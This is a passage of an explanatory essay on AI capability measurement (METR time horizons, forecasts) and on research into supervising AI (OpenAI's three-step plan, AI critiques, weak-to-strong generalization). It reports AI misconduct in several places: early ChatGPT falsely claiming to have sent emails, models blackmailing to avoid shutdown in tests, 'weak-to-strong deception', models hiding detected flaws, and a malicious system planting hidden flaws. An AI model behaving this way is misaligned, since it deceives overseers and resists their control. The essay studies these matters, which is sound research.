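In the May 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman about surprising cases of generalisation. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email, which they had no means of doing. The reply was just what a competent assistant would write after sending one, so a rater could not have detected the problem from its style. OpenAI fixed this with roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked some ability, and the correction carried over to abilities the examples had not mentioned.

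Errors also build up over a long task, as in the earlier example with 50 steps. A model that gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others, completes the task with probability $p^n$. It has an even chance of success when

$$n = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log p}$$

| Success on each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
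|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Someone who asks the 95% model 20 separate questions has about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes. With the 99% model, the chance is about four in five. An evening's conversation might not be enough to tell the two apart, but the better model is about 60 times as likely to succeed at a task with 100 steps.

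Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. They can do better by noticing and repairing mistakes, or worse if one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider does not always help, because the model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

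GPT-4 was bad at recovering from its mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that a November 2023 version had kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed attempts, even though those attempts were at harder tasks. Human feedback on single answers had given GPT-4's predecessors no practice at recovering. In May 2024, Schulman told Patel that most training data still consisted of single steps, and that the models could "get stuck and get lost".

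### Measuring work by the time it takes people

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they wanted a measure that would put GPT-2 and the models of 2025 on one scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and had each model attempt the same tasks about eight times. The shortest tasks took people a second or so and the longest took 30 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. They found it by fitting this curve:

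$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time people took on the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As in the reward model's loss, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

The horizons for the period since 2019 run as follows:

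| Model | Approximate 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Best models at ChatGPT's launch (late 2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes |

The GPT-2 and o3 figures come from Kwa and colleagues, the late-2022 figure from AI Directory's summary of METR's data, and the GPT-4 figure from METR's own chart. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested a later one that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

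In METR's tasks, a person needs three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and nine minutes to find a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. A model with a horizon of 30 seconds was still far from being able to do a programmer's job.

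The same model could write, in one reply, an essay that would take a person an hour. Kwa and colleagues stress that a horizon always applies to a particular kind of work, and the models of 2022 had a far longer horizon in writing than in software. Someone who saw the essay might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that other hour-long work was within reach.

Reliable work was further off still, because the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. With a ratio of five, $b$ is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of five minutes would complete around 10% of one-hour tasks and 2% of eight-hour tasks. If errors built up at a constant rate, it would complete even fewer. An hour contains 12 five-minute stretches, and a model with a 50% chance of getting through each would complete a one-hour task with probability $0.5^{12}$, or about one in 4,000.

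The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. If they do, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's later figures for one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, come close to this, at about 20 and 55 minutes. The larger gap that Kwa and colleagues found across models suggests that something else matters too, such as tasks that take people equally long differing in how hard they may be for a model.

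The horizon estimates are rough. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained METR's code to fix problems in it, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but could change their doubling time by less than 10%.

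A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a model. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's five-minute horizon is particularly uncertain, because a small change in ability at that level would move it a lot.

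### The opposite mistake

Some people mistook fluent answers for general intelligence, while others expected too little of the models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks. He reviewed the first year's predictions in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022. It scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress in mathematics than the forecasters had. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges they had thought 90% likely. Progress was slower than forecast only on a test of image classifiers' resistance to tampering.

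The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its working, made many attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. It was not trained on human preferences. So the biggest surprise in measured ability came from more pretraining and more attempts per problem, in the same months that InstructGPT was making models more pleasant to use.

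Errors compound over long tasks, which helps explain how people could both overestimate models and underestimate their progress. A model that gets 99% of steps right already seems close to perfect in conversation, so people can easily become overconfident about how it will do on long tasks. Raising its success rate to 99.9% hardly changes a conversation but lets it complete tasks ten times as long, and anyone judging progress by single answers would miss most of that improvement.

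This kind of underestimate has continued. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that on 14 January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her software forecasts "much too conservative". The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

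### What AI can do in December 2026

METR's latest results extend the measure with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

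AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field so far. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month.

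Models completed these very long chains of reasoning even though a simple calculation of compounding errors implied that they would fail. A proof checker can reject a faulty step, so a mistake need not invalidate the steps after it. Mathematics and code also suit training on checkable rewards, which has driven much of the progress in both.

AI is also speeding up the development of AI. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic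 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

The models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought understanding the gap would take much more work.

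### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast or goal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecasters, August 2021: about 13% on MATH by June 2022 | Far too low, since the result was 50% |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about capability |
| De Freitas, May 2022: what remains is mostly scale | Partly right, but new training methods also mattered |
| Schulman, October 2022: models proclaimed as AGI that then fall short | Right |
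| Schulman, October 2022: AI better than people at most jobs in about five years | Not met, with ten months left |
| Altman, January 2023: a gradual and disputed transition to AGI | Right so far |
| Leike, July 2023: an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 | Not met |
| Schulman, May 2024: whole coding projects within one or two years | Right |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025: month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | Probably too late |
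| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | Too low |

Someone soon proclaimed an AGI, as Schulman had expected. In March 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that people could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Leike's complaint that the same model was not smart enough to help with his research came four months later. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*.

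Marcus's complaint about reliability was fair for the models of 2022, but his title predicted that progress would hit a wall, and models have since progressed from half-minute tasks to week-long ones. Today's mathematical systems pair a neural network with a symbolic proof checker, which slightly resembles the hybrid he wanted, but the network finds the arguments and the program only checks them.

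Leike was describing a goal, which he said depended on having a capable enough model. He divided the work into running machine-learning experiments and deciding which ones were worth running. He expected AI to get very good at the first task in any case, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has improved a lot. Designing a useful evaluation belongs to the second, and none of the models produced one for METR's staff.

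Kwa and colleagues' main forecast assumed that the trend since 2019 would continue, but they noted that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 held, models could do month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026. A working month is 167 hours, about four times a working week. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is a week and models' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month by the middle of 2027.

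Schulman's forecast about jobs runs until October 2027. By the same extrapolation, models would by then complete software tasks that take a person about two months, so task length would rule out much less work than it did in 2022. But most jobs don't consist of software tasks with checkable answers, and many involve physical work. When Patel asked him in 2024 what might still hold models back once they could work coherently for a long time, Schulman was unsure, but suggested that human experts might have better taste and deal better with ambiguity, particularly in research. METR found a gap of about that kind in its newest tests.

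## How the results changed research on supervising AI

Leike concluded from InstructGPT's success that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was easier than he had feared. Critics replied that the project had not addressed the hard part, because its labellers could judge nearly everything the model wrote, and that it had mainly made AI more profitable. Neither side thought human feedback would be enough for systems more capable than the people judging them, and researchers went on to experiment with ways to supplement it.

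### How much one success should count

When Leike began working on human feedback, for the 2017 experiments with Atari games, he thought there was a reasonable chance it would fail, because methods that trained one neural network against another were notoriously unreliable at the time. The experiments worked, and InstructGPT surprised him again. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he called the hundredfold figure for labellers' preferences "absolutely wild" and wrote that even a fivefold one would have amazed him. He was also struck that InstructGPT needed so few training episodes that people could have scored every one by hand.

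Jan Leike told Daniel Filan in July 2023 that if InstructGPT, the first serious attempt, had failed, he would have had to believe that alignment was harder than he thought, so he had to treat its success as evidence that alignment was easier. He put the chance that some version of OpenAI's plan would align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. InstructGPT was only one of his reasons, and he did not think RLHF itself would be the solution.

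His logic is sound, but how much the success should raise someone's confidence depends on how likely they thought it was even if superintelligence can't be aligned. Suppose someone is 50% confident that superintelligence can be aligned, and thinks InstructGPT had a 95% chance of working if it can and a 50% chance if it can't. InstructGPT's success raises their confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. If they had put the second chance at 90%, their confidence would rise only to 51%. The critics were closer to the second position, since a method that relies on human judges should work on tasks people can judge, even if superintelligence can't be aligned. Leike partly agreed, comparing the alignment of today's models to playing a game on easy mode, where losing would be a bad sign but winning doesn't guarantee success on hard mode.

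### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF in January 2023. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train the model to take actions they rate highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because an AI might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to had the more mundane objection that human judgements cost too much to train on. Once the basic method worked, researchers could study its deeper faults in real systems. Many of the proposed remedies would also need the same machinery.

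Some critics argued that RLHF speeds up AI by making it more profitable. He answered that it had had little effect on revenue so far, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Another criticism was that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid anything that looks bad. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately train them with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results.

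In the most forceful reply in the comments, a critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano pointed out that the underlying models had also improved, and that ChatGPT was easy to use and designed for conversation. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic doubted this, saying that RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot will say, and that offensive replies had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

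The experiments described earlier give each view some support. In 73% of comparisons, OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on example answers, so reinforcement learning added something. But LIMA, which had supervised training on only 1,000 examples, later did well against a model trained with RLHF.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of a product launch, for which RLHF was only partly responsible.

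Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. That is fair, but an early start also brings the commercial effects forward, so the value of the work depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano acknowledged that he had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. They turned out to need models about a hundred times more powerful, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He found this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference.

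### OpenAI's plan in three steps

In August 2022 Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan for aligning AGI. The first step was to train models on human feedback, as with InstructGPT. OpenAI did not expect this to be enough for AGI, because the method relies on people accurately judging what the system is doing. People can't easily find every flaw in a large body of code, and a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

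The second step was to train AI systems to help the human judges. OpenAI's main approach was recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as pointing out a mistake. That model then helps them judge a harder task, and a model trained on those judgements can help with a harder one still. OpenAI counted its earlier work on summarising books and answering questions from the web as a start. Chapter summaries can help people judge a summary of a book they haven't read, and WebGPT's quotations help people check its claims.

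The third step was to have AI do alignment research, with people mostly reviewing the results. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and hoped that AI systems could find one. These systems would need to match people only at alignment research, so OpenAI expected them to be easier to align than a general-purpose system.

The last two steps both rely on work being easier to judge than to produce. Leike's examples in December 2022 included smartphones, sports and academic papers. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Chance could explain much of this agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

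He also gave cases where judging is harder. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than checking it for traps.

OpenAI acknowledged two more risks in the plan. An AI assistant's biases could spread into all the judgments it helps people make, and even the least capable system that could usefully do alignment research might be dangerous if it were not already aligned.

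### AI critics for human judges

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the second step in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned models with supervised learning to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by the best model.

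With the model's help, labellers found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. When the model had written the summary, labellers found a flaw in 78% of cases with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

Labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers added a control. They asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw.

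| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly fell, so the help was real, but labellers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The experiment did not test the plan in the situation it was meant for, because labellers could have judged each summary themselves by reading the passage carefully. Leike suggested that the model may have helped so much because they "aren't actually that careful". Evidence that AI can make up for inattention is useful, but it does not show that AI can make up for a lack of knowledge.

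Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect flaws that they did not put into words. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers picked the best one by two methods. One used the model's own estimate of whether an answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. The model's estimate picked better answers, so it contained information that was missing from the critiques. This gap matters because a person who cannot see a flaw gets little help from a model that detects it without reporting it. The gap did not shrink as the models got larger, which worried Leike, although he found it surprisingly small and later attempts at OpenAI to produce a clear example of it had failed.

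Later work has tried other kinds of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports debate, one of the methods that had failed on early models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) is more cautious. It cites experiments in which people working with an AI answered questions better than either did alone, but notes that the benefit depends heavily on the task. It also treats people's preference for evidence that agrees with them as a problem for the whole approach.

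### Random checks, and why Leike wanted more

Even with good helpers, people can check only a small part of what an AI system does. Leike's first plan was to make the unchecked part as similar as possible to the checked part. If judges pick tasks at random from everything the system does, the remaining tasks come from the same distribution, and the results for the sample are a fair guide to the whole. The plan therefore did not rely on the model behaving well on unfamiliar kinds of task. Leike told Filan that he had wanted to avoid relying on this because neural networks are not very good at it and researchers understand it poorly.

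Suppose a system completes a million tasks, and judges check 3,000 of them at random and find no failures. The judges can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows for up to about 1,000 failures among the million, which might be too many if a single failure could be a disaster. The estimate also covers only failures that the judges would recognise.

By July 2023 Leike had changed his mind, partly because Sutskever kept asking what would be possible if researchers did understand generalisation. With that understanding, people could train a model on easy tasks that they could judge with confidence, and rely on it to apply the same standard to harder ones. A new team at OpenAI, driven mainly by Collin Burns, began studying this. Leike also hoped to train one model this way and another with AI-assisted judging, then have each check the other's answers.

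### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody could yet run the experiment that mattered most, in which people supervise an AI more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small AI model. Their models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For each task they followed three steps:

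1. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with perfect supervision} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

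Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct answers. If the student gets 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the two scores, a PGR of 50%. A student that only copied its teacher would get 60%, a PGR of zero.

A student can do better than its teacher because it already has much of the necessary knowledge from pretraining, so the labels mainly need to indicate which task to do. This is another example of elicitation, and it works best when the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn. If a teacher always labelled the longer answer as better, the student could learn that rule instead of the intended task.

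Burns and colleagues tried 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | PGR with the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, with the weakest teacher and largest student |
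| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting human preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 30–40% |

The extra method for language tasks rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. In chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest. Neither method worked in every setting.

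The last row matters most for RLHF, because a reward model does the same task. If a weak teacher correctly predicted people's choices 60% of the time and perfect supervision gave 75%, a PGR of 10% would leave the student at 61.5%. Part of the improvement to 30–40% came from first training the student on the conversations without the preference labels. The rest came from stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers called cheating because finding that moment requires the correct answers. Without early stopping, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes.

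In this task, the "correct" answers were human preferences, so even full recovery would only have meant predicting ordinary raters' choices well. The experiment also stopped before reinforcement learning, so it did not test whether these reward models would stay accurate when a policy learned to exploit their errors, as in the overoptimisation experiments. The results support Burns and colleagues' conclusion that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

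They also gave two reasons why even their better results might be too optimistic. First, the large models' pretraining data included plenty of human-level answers, so the knowledge was fairly easy to bring out, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text. Second, the students had never learned to imitate small AI models, while a future system trained on human writing would be very good at imitating people. It might predict what its human judges would say, including their mistakes, and answer accordingly.

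### What happened to the idea

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to take imitation seriously. For tasks where the answer is a number, it proves that

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

where $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of answers. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof assumes that the student is able to learn the truth, and that it ends up as close to the teacher's labels as the range of functions it can learn allows. Whatever disagreement remains consists of mistakes that the student could not reproduce. A student able to copy its teacher perfectly would have no disagreement left, and so no guaranteed improvement. In the original experiments,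 larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, which was encouraging, but a model that can simulate people well might not have that difficulty.

Other work has focused on which labels to use. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model selects when to use the teacher's labels. This worked in all of the paper's experiments, although the strong and weak models differed only in size. The paper also cites evidence of "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well on subjects within its teacher's knowledge and badly on others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned teacher can pass its misalignment on to the student. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines this line of research with the use of critiques.

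By January 2026 Leike was working on alignment at Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. In *Alignment is not solved* he reported large improvements during 2025 in automated audits, where one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Simple measures had been very effective. His colleagues made some new training examples, prompts and reward data to stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour in tests was essentially zero.

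People could still read and understand what those models wrote, however, so this was still an easier version of the problem. Researchers continued to measure progress with PGR, but Leike reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", his term for difficult tasks with no clear right answer. His team had worked on these for much of 2025 and did not know why its methods had not helped. If people could not make a model's judgement about research reliable, he thought they could compensate by letting it try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

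One reader objected that this depends on the replications making different mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups have different blind spots, whereas copies of one model share theirs. A research project also involves too many small judgements, such as what to plot or which result looks odd, for anyone to check them all. The objection is strong where a result depends on judgement, but much weaker where a program can test the result.

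Others at the time had similarly mixed views. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for an audience at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite its title. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

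### How far training carries over

Leike's hopes depend on models applying what they learn to cases that nobody has checked. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, and said that another student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

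The following month, Patel (2025) made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they were not, AGI was not close. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that a human worker doesn't need a new training programme for each such task, and that most jobs contain hundreds of them.

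The dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Patel acknowledged that a company might train common skills in advance because doing so once is cheaper than doing it for every customer. One reply to his essay suggested that training on enough different environments could produce a general ability to act in new situations, much as pretraining on varied text produced general knowledge. Models can now finish much longer tasks than when he wrote, but this does not settle the argument, because either wide training or good generalisation would produce that result. A better test would leave whole kinds of work out of training and measure how well the model did on them.

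Leike had trouble with fuzzy tasks, and METR found that models designed no useful evaluations. Both suggest that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. The training would lead us to expect this, since a program can supply unlimited rewards for mathematics and code, while open-ended work still depends on judges.

There is also strong evidence that training generalises widely, though much of it concerns behaviour more than skill. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data, and later experiments measured the same effect. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on six thousand examples of insecure code changed how it answered questions about humanity. The best evidence about skills comes from mathematics. The models that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could not have been trained on its solution, because none was known, so they must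 have carried their skills well beyond problems with known answers. But a proof checker could test the result, so the success does not show that judgement carries over as far when no such check exists.

Whether a model generalises the right behaviour also matters more than how widely it generalises. One possible approach is to teach models the reasons behind their rules, so that they can use those reasons in cases the rules do not cover.

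The insecure-code experiments offer some evidence that this could help. Training on the code made the model hostile, but not when the code was meant for a security class, so the apparent reason for an action changed what the model learned from it. This is far from showing that a model taught good reasons will act on them when no one can check. Researchers could test that as Burns and colleagues did, by teaching the reasons with easy cases and then trying the model on hard cases whose answers the researchers know but the model's teachers do not.
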